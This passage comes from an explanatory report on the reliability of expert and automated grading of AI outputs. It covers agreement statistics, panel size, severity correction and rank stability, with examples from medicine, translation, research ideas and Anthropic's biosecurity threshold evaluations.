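When the researchers merged the two "agree" points and the two "disagree" points, the share of matching ratings rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Many clinicians had therefore differed only in how strongly they agreed or disagreed. But merging also makes chance matches more likely. If two clinicians each approved 85% of the outputs at random, their ratings would match about 75% of the time. AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, but like AC1 it can remain high when nearly all ratings are favourable.

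The instructions may have added to the disagreement by requiring clinicians to imagine an expert's answer before scoring and compare the output with it. Clinicians who imagined different answers would be judging the same output against different standards. Eight of the 15 said they were only "somewhat confident" that they could form a suitable comparison. They may also have disagreed about whether a dimension applied. For answers to the Reddit questions, more than 30% of the ratings for referencing were "not applicable".

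Agreement was lower in some other medical reviews and higher in others. In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, the ICC for a single surgeon's scores was 0.36 for ChatGPT's answers and 0.34 for Claude's, somewhat above the 0.27 in the diabetes study by Guo and colleagues. In *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, two experts scored models' answers to 100 cases, with an ICC of 0.89 for the total score. They also agreed well on whether an answer contained unsafe advice, with a kappa of 0.78.

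The ICC was high even though the models' average scores were between 20.6 and 22.5 out of 24, and scores crowded near the top usually lower an ICC. The two experts probably agreed because a laboratory case often has a definite diagnosis they can check the answer against, whereas the surgeons had to decide for themselves what a worried patient needed to know about blood clots.

Safety seems to be one of the harder dimensions to agree on. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* asked four clinical raters to judge replies that Nigerian health workers had written with and without help from a GPT model. Fleiss' kappa for safety was 0.50 with the model's help and 0.44 without it, the lowest of any dimension. Kappa for completeness was 0.71 with help and 0.66 without. Raters can check completeness against a mental list, but judging safety also requires predicting what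 a patient will do with the reply.

The reasons for these differences are hard to isolate because most research teams design their own review. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) surveyed 71 health studies and found that panels generally had five or fewer members and that researchers often wrote their own rubrics.

### Two reviews of mental health answers

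*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the lowest agreement, although the study followed most of the usual advice. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute calibration session with practice scoring, then scored 360 responses from four models without knowing which model had written each one. They used five-point scales with a description at every point. The ICC for a single psychiatrist ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight dimensions.

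The lowest value was for boundaries, meaning how clearly a response explained the limits of an AI system. Psychiatrist C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. On average, A scored this dimension 1.7 points higher than C. These differences in severity are much larger than those in HealthBench, where a yes/no label leaves less room for them.

Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20. Alpha can be negative just because one psychiatrist scores more severely than another. If A gave every response a 4 and C gave every response a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither ranked any response above another. The −0.20 therefore doesn't establish Jafari and colleagues' interpretation that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low.

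Alpha can be negative when raters agree closely. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far models recognised a user's delusions from day to day. Alpha was 0.76 overall but slightly below zero for four models, even though these were among the models on which the raters agreed most. It was negative because these models almost never got past the lowest stage of recognition.

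The psychiatrists disagreed more about responses on dangerous subjects. Their scores differed from the mean for the same response by an average of 0.60 points for responses about hallucinations and about suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 for those about ADHD. The gap between suicidal thoughts and ADHD is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

Clinicians can agree about suicide risk, however. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and users, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.77. All three gave the same rating in 336 of 450 comparisons, and two of the three agreed in another 113.

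Their form listed 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a direct question about suicidal thoughts. Fixed rules used these items to place each dimension in one of four categories, based on the most serious fault. The researchers checked agreement after every 30 conversations and gave the clinicians feedback.

Experts could easily disagree about whether a chatbot needs to remind users that it is an AI. Under this rubric's guidance on boundaries, a chatbot that fails to do so is rated "suboptimal but low potential for harm". Clinicians must give that rating whether they think the reminder is essential or unnecessary, unless they find a more serious fault.

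The comparison does not prove that the list of behaviours caused the higher agreement. The simulated users ranged from no suicide risk to immediate risk, and such variety tends to raise alpha. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company whose researchers led the study, and may have shared its habits. Still, the result is good evidence that clinicians can agree about such sensitive conversations.

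### Do experts agree with themselves?

If a physician gives an answer a 4 today and a 2 next month, with no new information, at least one of the scores is wrong by the physician's own standard. Having experts score the same answers again is therefore the most direct way to measure how much of their disagreement is inconsistency. Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that existing benchmarks for generated text lack these repeat scores from their human raters.

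*Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, a study on jaw surgery and related treatment, has a suitable design. The researchers selected 20 of the 60 chatbot answers to be scored again four weeks after the first scoring, in a new random order and with the chatbot's name hidden.

Studies that report "intra-rater reliability" do not always test whether a reviewer gives the same output the same grade twice. *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity* (Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues, 2025) reports values between 0.70 and 1.0 for two reviewers of advice on back and leg pain, but the reviewers graded three different answers that each chatbot had given to the same question. If a chatbot recommended a scan once and advised against it the next time, even a perfectly consistent reviewer would have to change the grade.

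Evidence from outside AI suggests that an expert's judgments of the same case can vary widely. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline finding, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that such inconsistency might make up 20% to 40% of HealthBench's leftover variance, but this is a guess.

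The hospital could measure it directly. In the earlier example, the remainder in the accuracy scores had a variance of 0.3. Suppose the physicians score the same answers again after four weeks, and the differences between their first and second scores have a standard deviation of 0.7. A difference contains the momentary error of two scores, so the variance of one score's momentary error is half the variance of the differences:

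momentary variance = 0.7² / 2 = 0.245

Most of the remainder would then be momentary inconsistency, and only about 0.055 would be lasting differences of opinion about particular answers. If the standard deviation were 0.4, inconsistency would account for just 0.08 and lasting differences for the other 0.22. The physicians would disagree equally often in both cases, but in the second they would have more lasting differences to discuss.

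### Error or a legitimate difference?

Two experts may keep disagreeing because one of them is wrong. For example, an expert who doesn't know about a new safety warning will give an answer the same wrong score every time. Other disagreements remain after everyone knows the facts, because the experts want different things from an answer.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed each of their psychiatrists after the scoring, and argue that the psychiatrists differed in this second way. Psychiatrist A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and tended to pass those that could not. Psychiatrist B worried that a safe but cold response might drive a person away from help. Psychiatrist C looked for attention to the user's culture and wanted the AI to state its limits explicitly. All three are recognisable ways of practising psychiatry. If A gives a response a 4 and C gives it a 2, the average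 of 3 may not represent anyone's opinion.

The interviews make this explanation plausible, but they are weak evidence that it is the main cause. The researchers analysed them to explain the patterns in the scores, and most professionals can give a coherent reason for a habit. Also, only one psychiatrist represented each philosophy, so its effect can't be separated from how harshly that person usually scores. A stronger test would be to ask a larger group about their approach before they score anything, then check whether it predicts their scores on new responses.

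The paper's descriptions of its two harm scales also contradict each other. The methods define 5 as the best score on every dimension, but the results treat a high score as more harm. C gave the highest scores of the three experts on both scales, which could mean that C found the responses either the least harmful or the most harmful. Only the second reading fits the paper's account of C as consistently demanding.

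In HealthBench, missing facts affected how much physicians agreed, but unsettled medicine did not. This is weak support for the view that disagreement is error, because HealthBench's labels cover uncertainty about what is true and do not capture disagreement over what matters most, which is what divided the psychiatrists. Two physicians can know exactly how likely a headache is to be dangerous and still disagree about whether the risk justifies sending every such patient to an emergency room.

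Some differences in values also should not affect the score. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that the psychiatrists' opinions about whether AI should offer mental health support at all influenced their ratings. Such an opinion may be reasonable, but if it lowers the clarity score of a clear response, the score no longer measures clarity.

The hospital's staff can often find out why the physicians disagree by giving them any missing facts, clarifying the anchor and asking them to score the answer again some weeks later. If the scores then match, the first disagreement probably came from an error or a fault in the rubric. If A and B each repeat their original score and can explain it from the rubric, they probably disagree about what a good answer should do.

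The staff can settle some of these questions by policy. For instance, they can require every answer to include a notice to the patient that an AI wrote it. A physician who then ignores the rule is making an error, but because the rule is a convention, it does not show that the physicians who opposed it were wrong.

Where no policy applies, the staff can report each physician's scores separately and check whether the conclusion depends on whose standard they use. If A and C both rank the same model higher, their disagreement hardly matters for choosing between the two models. If C's standard reverses the order, an average would hide that reversal, which is the most important result. A statistical correction for severity also needs care, because it would remove the effect of C's principle along with any mere strictness.

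## How many experts and outputs does a conclusion need?

The hospital's staff might use the physicians' scores to conclude that a particular answer is good enough to send, that model X writes better answers than model Y, or that a model is good enough to use at all. Three physicians may be plenty for one of these conclusions and far too few for another.

To judge a single answer, the staff depend on the few scores it received, and scoring other answers barely helps. To compare two models, they can average over many answers, and a severe physician does little harm as long as that physician scores both models equally often. They can also average over many answers to decide whether a model meets a fixed standard, such as 4.0 for accuracy, but here a severe physician can change the result. If all three physicians score half a point too low, the comparison between the models is still fair, but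 a model that deserves a 4.2 gets a 3.7 and fails.

### Adding experts

The Spearman-Brown formula, from 1910, predicts how much more reliable an average becomes with each added expert:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here *r* is the reliability of one expert's score and *k* is the number of experts. Hallmen and André report both figures for TEACH, their set of practice parent–teacher conversations. Four school counselling experts each rated the same 24 conversations. The reliability of one expert's rating was 0.53, so the formula gives:

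4 × 0.53 / (1 + 3 × 0.53) = 0.82

Hallmen and André report this same value for the average of four. Both values come from the same ratings, so the match checks the arithmetic but does not test the prediction on new experts.

Two such experts would reach a reliability of 0.69, eight would reach 0.90 and sixteen 0.95, so each doubling of the panel adds less. The formula assumes that the added experts are as reliable as the first ones and make independent errors, so it does not account for errors they all share.

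In TEACH, only those 24 conversations had ratings from all four experts. The main data contain one expert's rating for each of 85 conversations, so 0.53 describes the reliability of those ratings better than 0.82 does.

For a single answer, the staff can calculate the uncertainty directly. In the hospital's example, severity has a variance of 0.1 and the remainder 0.3, so the 95% margin of error is:

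margin = 1.96 × √(0.4 / number of physicians)

The margin of error is 1.24 points with one physician, 0.72 with three and 0.39 with ten. An answer that averages 4.0 from three physicians could deserve anything from 3.3 to 4.7. Asking ten physicians about every answer would be wasteful, so the staff could start with three and add more only when the average is close to the cut-off.

### More experts or more tasks?

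Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this reasoning to several sources of error. Researchers first estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from outputs, experts, tasks and their combinations. They then use these estimates to predict how precise the scores would be under a different design. The usual version treats experts and tasks as samples from larger groups, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) does with essay tasks and raters.

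Suppose the hospital compares two models on the same questions, with these variances:

| Source of variance | Size |
|---|---|
| Some questions are harder for both models | 0.30 |
| Each model does better on different questions (model-by-question) | 0.30 |
| Some physicians are more severe | 0.10 |
| Some physicians have a lasting preference for one model (model-by-expert) | 0.02 |
| Everything else that affects a single score (the rest) | 0.28 |

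If each physician scores both models' answers to the same questions, the difficulty of the questions and the severity of the physicians affect both averages equally. The other three sources remain:

error variance = 0.30 / questions + 0.02 / physicians + 0.28 / scores per model

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses a formula of this kind to calculate the smallest difference between two averages that would count as statistically significant:

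smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error variance)

The staff can collect up to 60 scores for each model, and the table compares five ways to allocate them. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for one model's average, which matters when comparing that model with a fixed standard. This margin is larger than you would expect from the errors above because severity and difficulty no longer cancel out.

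| Design | Smallest detectable difference between models | Margin of error for one model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 6 physicians all score 10 questions | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 3 physicians all score 20 questions | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1 physician scores 60 questions | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 3 physicians divide 60 questions | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 6 physicians divide 60 questions | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The best designs use many questions and several physicians but collect only one score per answer. Scoring the same answer again reduces only the scoring error, while scoring an answer to a new question also reduces the error from the choice of questions. A single physician can compare models reasonably well but is poor at judging one model against a standard, because no other physician's scores offset that physician's severity.

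More questions cannot make up for too few experts. With one physician and unlimited questions, the smallest detectable difference would still be 0.39, because that physician's preference for one model affects every comparison. The smallest detectable difference is lower with six physicians who divide 60 questions.

Anand measured this limit by having nine models score 42 systems (14 models, each with three different prompts) from 0 to 5. On questions from MT-Bench, a test of chatbot conversations, one judge's reliability could not exceed 0.60 however many questions it scored. With only the six current-generation judges, the limit rose to 0.80, so it depends heavily on which models judge. With ordinary numbers of questions, the smallest detectable differences ranged from 0.41 to 1.24 points, while the median improvement in 60 published comparisons was 0.28.

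Human experts may differ less or more in their preferences than these judges did, so the hospital cannot use the same figures. But it is still worth improving the rubric before recruiting more people. Anand also found that the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 fell from 18 to 3 when the judges used MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers instead of a general rubric.

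The hospital's smallest detectable differences are somewhat optimistic, because a review would miss a true difference of that size about half the time. To calculate the difference a review would detect 80% of the time, the staff should replace 1.96 with 2.80, which raises the last design's figure from 0.32 to 0.45. They also need real estimates of the variances. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study for this, though a pilot with three physicians can give only a rough idea of how much physicians differ.

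### Who scores which outputs

If no two of the six physicians score the same answer, the staff cannot measure agreement. Having every physician score every answer lets the staff compare any two physicians directly, but it takes six times as many scores. Most large reviews need partial overlap between reviewers.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected professional translators' judgments of machine translations using two such designs. For English to German, seven translators worked in overlapping groups of three. A, B and C judged the first set of documents, B, C and D the second, and so on until the last group, G, A and B. A and E never judged the same document, but they can still be compared because other translators, such as C, judged documents in common with each of them.

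For English to Chinese, two groups of three translators each judged half of the documents. If one group had given lower scores, nobody could have told whether its members were harsher or its documents were harder to translate. The comparison between translation systems was still fair, because each translator who judged a document judged every system's version of it.

The comparison becomes unfair when experts score some models more often than others. Suppose models X and Y are equally good. Physician A, who averages 3.9, scores three quarters of X's answers and one quarter of Y's. Physician B, who would average 3.1 on the same answers, scores the rest:

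average for X = 0.75 × 3.9 + 0.25 × 3.1 = 3.7

average for Y = 0.25 × 3.9 + 0.75 × 3.1 = 3.3

The gap of 0.4 comes entirely from how the answers were assigned to physicians. Collecting more answers makes the problem worse, because the gap stays the same while its confidence interval shrinks. Such an assignment can happen by accident if the physicians take the next answer from a shared list and one of them works on the day most of X's answers arrive.

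Riley and colleagues tested how much assignment matters by repeatedly simulating studies from nearly 140,000 judgments. They counted how often a second study ranked the systems in the same order wherever the first had found a significant difference. For English to German, this happened about twice as often when the same translator judged every system's version of a document as when assignment was unrestricted. Judging each translation once also worked better than judging half as many documents twice, as in the hospital's budget.

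The advice to collect one score per output may not hold where raters differ more than trained translators do. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more raters once the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across items. On DICES, a set of non-expert ratings of chatbot conversations, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100.

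The hospital could assign ten questions to all six physicians and divide the rest among them. Each physician would score both models' answers to every question they receive. The shared questions should be spread through the review so that they also reveal drift in the scoring.

### Correcting for severity

If the assignment was uneven, the staff can try to correct the scores afterwards. One simple method subtracts each expert's average from their scores, then divides by the standard deviation of those scores. Riley and colleagues found that this helped most with uneven assignments, but they recommend it only weakly. The method assumes that every expert received equally good outputs. If one expert happened to receive the worst answers, the correction would treat the real faults in those answers as the expert's severity.

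A mixed model avoids this by estimating everything together:

score = overall average + model + question + severity + remainder

Physician B's low scores count as severity only if other physicians gave the same or similar answers higher scores. The method usually assumes that severity follows a bell curve, and it pulls the estimate for an expert with few scores toward the average. It also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

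The earlier formula for log-odds comes from many-facet Rasch models, which do not assume that the steps between scores are equal. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a version of these models for ratings of summaries. It splits the difficulty in the formula into the difficulty of scoring high on the dimension and the difficulty of getting from one score to the next. If an average physician is twice as likely to give an answer a 4 as a 3, a physician whose severity is 0.7 higher is equally likely to give either score, because the higher severity halves the odds.

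The basic model assumes that each expert's severity is fixed and that all experts are equally consistent. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) describes extensions that relax one or both assumptions, but each extension adds quantities to estimate. Supporters of the Rasch approach prefer to keep the model simple. They require the data to fit it, as *Rating the Raters* (2026) explains, because only then can they compare outputs regardless of who rated them. If an expert's scores don't fit, they treat that as a reason to look at what the expert did.

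Severity can also change with the task. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025), people, a language model and an older machine learning model scored teachers' work on two tasks, and they differed in severity much more on the second. A single correction for severity would not have fit both tasks.

Every correction also depends on how many answers the physicians have in common. With a remainder variance of 0.3, the difference between two physicians' scores for the same answer has a standard deviation of 0.77. If A and B share 20 answers, the 95% margin of error for their difference in severity is 0.34 points. With five shared answers it is 0.68, almost as large as the 0.8 that the staff want to correct. If A and B share no answers and no other physicians connect them through shared answers, the result depends on the assumption that both received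 answers of similar quality. Assigning answers fairly takes less work than correcting the scores and requires fewer assumptions.

### Why rankings can be steadier than scores

Experts who disagree about most individual outputs can still agree about which model is better. Riley and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly two translators ranked translation systems. Tau is 1 when the two rankings are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

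| Ranking based on | English to German | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| One document at a time | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| All documents the two translators shared | 0.69 | 0.85 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.29 means that two translators put about 65% of pairs of systems in the same order, and 0.85 means about 93%. The English-to-Chinese translators agreed less on single documents but more on the overall ranking of systems, so agreement on single outputs does not reliably predict agreement on the ranking.

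In *WHBench*, Maurya, Govindgari and Kumar (2026) found an even larger contrast between agreement on individual answers and agreement on rankings, using models as judges. They asked 22 models 47 questions about women's health, three times each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then scored the answers on 23 criteria, and the total determined whether an answer counted as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The two judges gave the same label only 51.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.24, but their rankings of the models had a rank correlation of 0.92.

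Each model's average covers about 141 answers, so errors in single scores largely cancel out. The averages ranged widely, from 35% to 72%, and almost any sensible judge would place the best model above the worst. The correlation is much weaker evidence about models with similar averages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 67.1% and GPT-5.4 averaged 66.8%, with confidence intervals that overlap almost completely. Those intervals use only one judge's scores, so they don't account for disagreement between the two judges.

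A steady ranking can also hide differences in safety, which matter most to the hospital. Those two models had almost the same average, but 27% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers and 47.5% of GPT-5.4's contained unsafe advice or left out something important for safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the primary judge, and it may have favoured its own style even though it did not see the models' names.

Later translation studies have built on the work of Riley and colleagues. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) had the same three professional translators judge each translation under three methods, so that differences between translators would not be mistaken for differences between methods. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) tests stability by checking whether subsets of 10% to 90% of the scores give the same ranking as the full set. This test is easier to pass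 than repeating the study, because each subset is drawn from the full set and contains no new raters.

A ranking that stays the same when the evaluation is repeated may still depend on the evaluation method. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) found that different methods ranked the same translation systems differently because they weight qualities differently. Adding experts and documents would make each method's ranking more precise, but it would not make the rankings agree.

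### Deciding whether a model passes a threshold

AI developers use expert scores to decide whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published one such decision in 2025 in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report released with the model. In a biosecurity trial, groups of 8 to 10 people wrote plans with or without the model's help, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

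The plans averaged 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with it, an improvement by a factor of 2.53. Anthropic had decided that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule out the need for stronger safeguards.

That caution was justified. The "± 13%" could be the standard deviation among participants or a 95% confidence interval. If it is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the 95% interval for the factor is about 1.8 to 3.6. If it is a confidence interval, the range is about 1.4 to 4.4. Both ranges include 2.8 and exclude 5.

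Neither range includes possible errors in grading. If the graders had given every plan five points less, the averages would have been 20% and 58%, and their ratio 2.9, above the limit. With five points more, the ratio would have been 2.3. Using the same graders for both groups makes the difference between their averages fair, but the graders' severity can still change the ratio or whether a score passes a fixed threshold. In the same system card, Anthropic described another test that experts graded by hand as having low scoring reliability.

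A small panel is enough when the result is far from the threshold. In a trial for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, 12 biologists wrote laboratory protocols with the model's help, and graders counted critical failures. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the average had been below 1.8 failures. The average was 4.3, and even the best protocol had two. Twelve participants are enough to conclude that the result wasn't notable, unless the graders were far too strict.

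More than a dozen experts rated how much the same model would help them, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a description at every point. Anthropic would treat a median of 2 or more as a meaningful sign that the model had reached a lower danger threshold. If at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, gave the model a 4, Anthropic would treat that as a sign that it had plausibly reached a higher threshold. The median was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

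The larger the panel, the stronger the evidence that a score nobody gave is rare among experts. If a third of all suitable experts would give a 4, the chance that none of 12 randomly chosen experts would is (2/3)¹², or less than 1%. With eight experts it is 4%, and with three it is 30%.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports ratings on the same scale. The biology experts gave a median of 2. Two of the three chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0. Their average would be 2, a score that none of them gave. Anthropic concluded from these ratings and other tests, "with some uncertainty", that the model did not cross the higher threshold.

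An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees with the conclusion but criticises how much that conclusion depends on subjective ratings from possibly fewer than ten experts. It recommends recruiting more experts and having outsiders check the evidence. More experts would help most in chemistry, where a single additional rating could change the results. They would also show whether the score of 0 came from one harsh rater or from a weakness that other specialists would also find.

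## What can expert scores be used for outside the review?

The hospital's scores describe the answers the physicians read. The staff may also want to use the scores to predict how patients will fare with the model's answers, or to check whether an automated grader could score the next thousand answers. Scores that worked well in the review can be unsuitable for either use.

### Predicting how research ideas turn out

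When experts score a piece of work before anyone acts on it, the score is partly a forecast that researchers can check later. The most thorough check of this kind concerns research ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. An agent built on the now-obsolete Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics.

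Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, then wrote 298 reviews without knowing the source of each idea. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality from 1 to 10. Each scale had written descriptions for at least six of its ten points. For example, a 5 for novelty meant that the idea differed from earlier work but not enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that it probably differed enough.

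A model rewrote every idea in the same style, and one of the authors checked that the human ideas had kept their content. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI and human ideas apart were right 50% of the time, so the blinding probably worked.

The agent's top-ranked ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the human ideas. Differences in feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall quality could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs during the study.

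Reviewers agreed little despite the anchors. Si and colleagues repeatedly split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted them the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The same measure gave 71.9% for submissions to a machine learning conference, whose reviewers can see experimental results.

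The follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics and were each randomly assigned an idea. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work, and each wrote a short paper. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. Four or five reviewers then scored each project, again without knowing who or what had produced the idea.

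| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas fell by between 1.0 and 2.0 points on every score, while the human ideas fell only on the overall score. The AI ideas ended up scoring lower than the human ideas, but when each idea is counted once, that final gap could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the AI ideas fell further, because the difference in decline was statistically significant on all four scores.

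Some of that difference may come from luck in the first review. The AI ideas that the researchers carried out averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all AI ideas in 2024. The human ideas they carried out averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all human ideas. If unusually lenient or severe reviewers caused these gaps, new reviewers would have closed them even without experiments. That could explain up to about 0.8 points, less than half, of the 1.8-point difference in how far effectiveness scores fell.

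The first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would go, and many assumed they would succeed. One called an AI idea's prospects "pretty hard to predict" and made a good score conditional on the results. The reviewers in the follow-up could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The plans for six of the AI ideas, but none of the human ideas, included human evaluation of the outputs that the researchers replaced with automatic evaluation to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the conclusions.

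The 2024 scores may accurately reflect how promising the ideas looked on paper, but they were poor forecasts. They predicted a lead for the AI ideas that never appeared, and they were little help in telling good ideas from bad ones within each source. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after it was carried out was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.6, respectively.

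Anchors, blinding and a large panel could not make up for information the reviewers lacked. The hospital's physicians face a similar problem if they score how helpful an answer will be to a patient they have never met.

### Correcting for unreliable scores

Low correlations are hard to interpret because random error in either set of scores weakens them. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman published a correction that estimates the correlation without this error:

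corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of first scores × reliability of second scores)

Hallmen and André apply it to the 24 parent–teacher conversations that four experts had all rated for helpfulness, with a reliability of 0.82 for their average and 0.53 for one expert. Each conversation also had a separate overall rating from one of the four, which they treat as equally reliable to one helpfulness rating. The observed correlation between the average and this single rating was 0.57:

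corrected correlation = 0.57 / √(0.82 × 0.53) = 0.57 / 0.66 = 0.86

The two sets of ratings therefore seem to measure nearly the same quality, although 0.57 looks modest.

The correction assumes that the errors in the two sets are independent, which is doubtful here because the same four experts supplied both. An expert who disliked one student probably marked that student down twice. Such shared errors raise the observed correlation, and the corrected figure then includes this increase as if it were real agreement. The corrected figure would be about 0.75 if an expert's errors on the two items had a correlation of 0.5, and 0.64 if the errors were identical.

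The correction also magnifies the uncertainty from a small sample. With 24 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the observed correlation runs from about 0.22 to 0.79. Dividing both ends by 0.66 gives 0.33 to 1.20, although no correlation can exceed 1.

Unreliable scores probably weakened the correlations for the research ideas too, but correcting for this does not make the scores good forecasts. The correlation of −0.09 would stay negative, and if both sets of scores had a reliability of 0.4, the correlation of 0.16 for human ideas would rise only to 0.40.

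The corrected figure helps show whether two measures capture the same quality. To measure how well the physicians' actual scores predict something, the hospital should use the uncorrected correlation, because its decisions will rest on scores that contain the error.

### Checking scores against facts

The reviewers in the follow-up could have shared some of the first panel's blind spots. A test against known facts avoids this problem. For example, the hospital could hide ten dangerous mistakes among the answers, much as *EduPanel* planted errors. If the physicians caught eight, their true detection rate could still be anywhere from 44% to 97%, so a precise estimate would require more than ten planted mistakes. These mistakes should also resemble those that models make, which may be harder to spot than those a colleague invents.

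Another option is to examine the patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (2026) describes a study in two outpatient clinics in Kano, Nigeria, where a model gives health workers an instant second opinion on their care plans. In earlier studies, reviewers judged the quality of care from patients' records. Because a record leaves out any symptoms the health worker missed, reviewers could only check whether the plan fit the symptoms written down. In Kano, blinded physicians therefore assessed the same patients independently, and the researchers also used objective medical test results.

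The hospital's panel sees only what patients write, and a patient may not mention a medicine such as warfarin. The staff could phone a sample of patients a week later to ask which medicines they take and what they did after reading the answer.

### Comparing automated graders with experts

Researchers also use expert scores to check automated graders, which are faster and cheaper than experts. For GDPval, its test of professional tasks, OpenAI trained a model to make the same comparisons as the experts. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the model agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

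The gap between the experts and the grader is proportionally larger after subtracting chance agreement. If chance agreement is 51%, as in the earlier illustration, the experts agreed 20 percentage points more often than chance and the grader only 15, or three quarters as much. Patwardhan and colleagues offer the grader as a cheaper substitute but still recommend grading by experts.

Results in medicine depend on the dimension being rated. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment Between User-Generated Ophthalmology Questions*, a senior ophthalmologist, a trainee and a model rated a sample of 640 answers about eye problems. The table shows kappa for each pair of raters.

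| Dimension | Model and ophthalmologist | Model and trainee | Ophthalmologist and trainee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Empathy | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Completeness | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The model's agreement with each doctor was higher than the doctors' agreement with each other on accuracy and empathy, but lower on completeness. An average across the three dimensions would have hidden the lower agreement on completeness.

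*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Rwandan study, found a similar unevenness. Six general practitioners with three to five years of experience evaluated responses to 524 questions from community health workers. They read 416 of the question–response pairs in English and 108 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. The hospital and the national health agency chose doctors whose judgment would represent frontline care in the country, so the study tested graders against a local standard. Each evaluation cost about $9.

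In the preprint *Human Evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, doctors and five models scored responses written by people and by AI on 11 criteria. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on only four.

Automated graders do better when the categories are well defined. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a model sorted real conversations between surgical patients and an AI into four categories. Its labels matched the physicians' reference labels in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.85. The overall results were also similar, so the model did not consistently rate the AI higher or lower than the physicians did.

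*Artificial Authority*, a review of such graders in healthcare, finds that they often match or exceed the average agreement between clinicians. It also warns that the labels limit what these comparisons can show. Clinicians disagree about subtle qualities such as harm and empathy, and few test sets contain many seriously harmful outputs. A grader can therefore score high on agreement with little evidence that it detects the answers a hospital most needs to stop.

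### Simple and elaborate grading prompts

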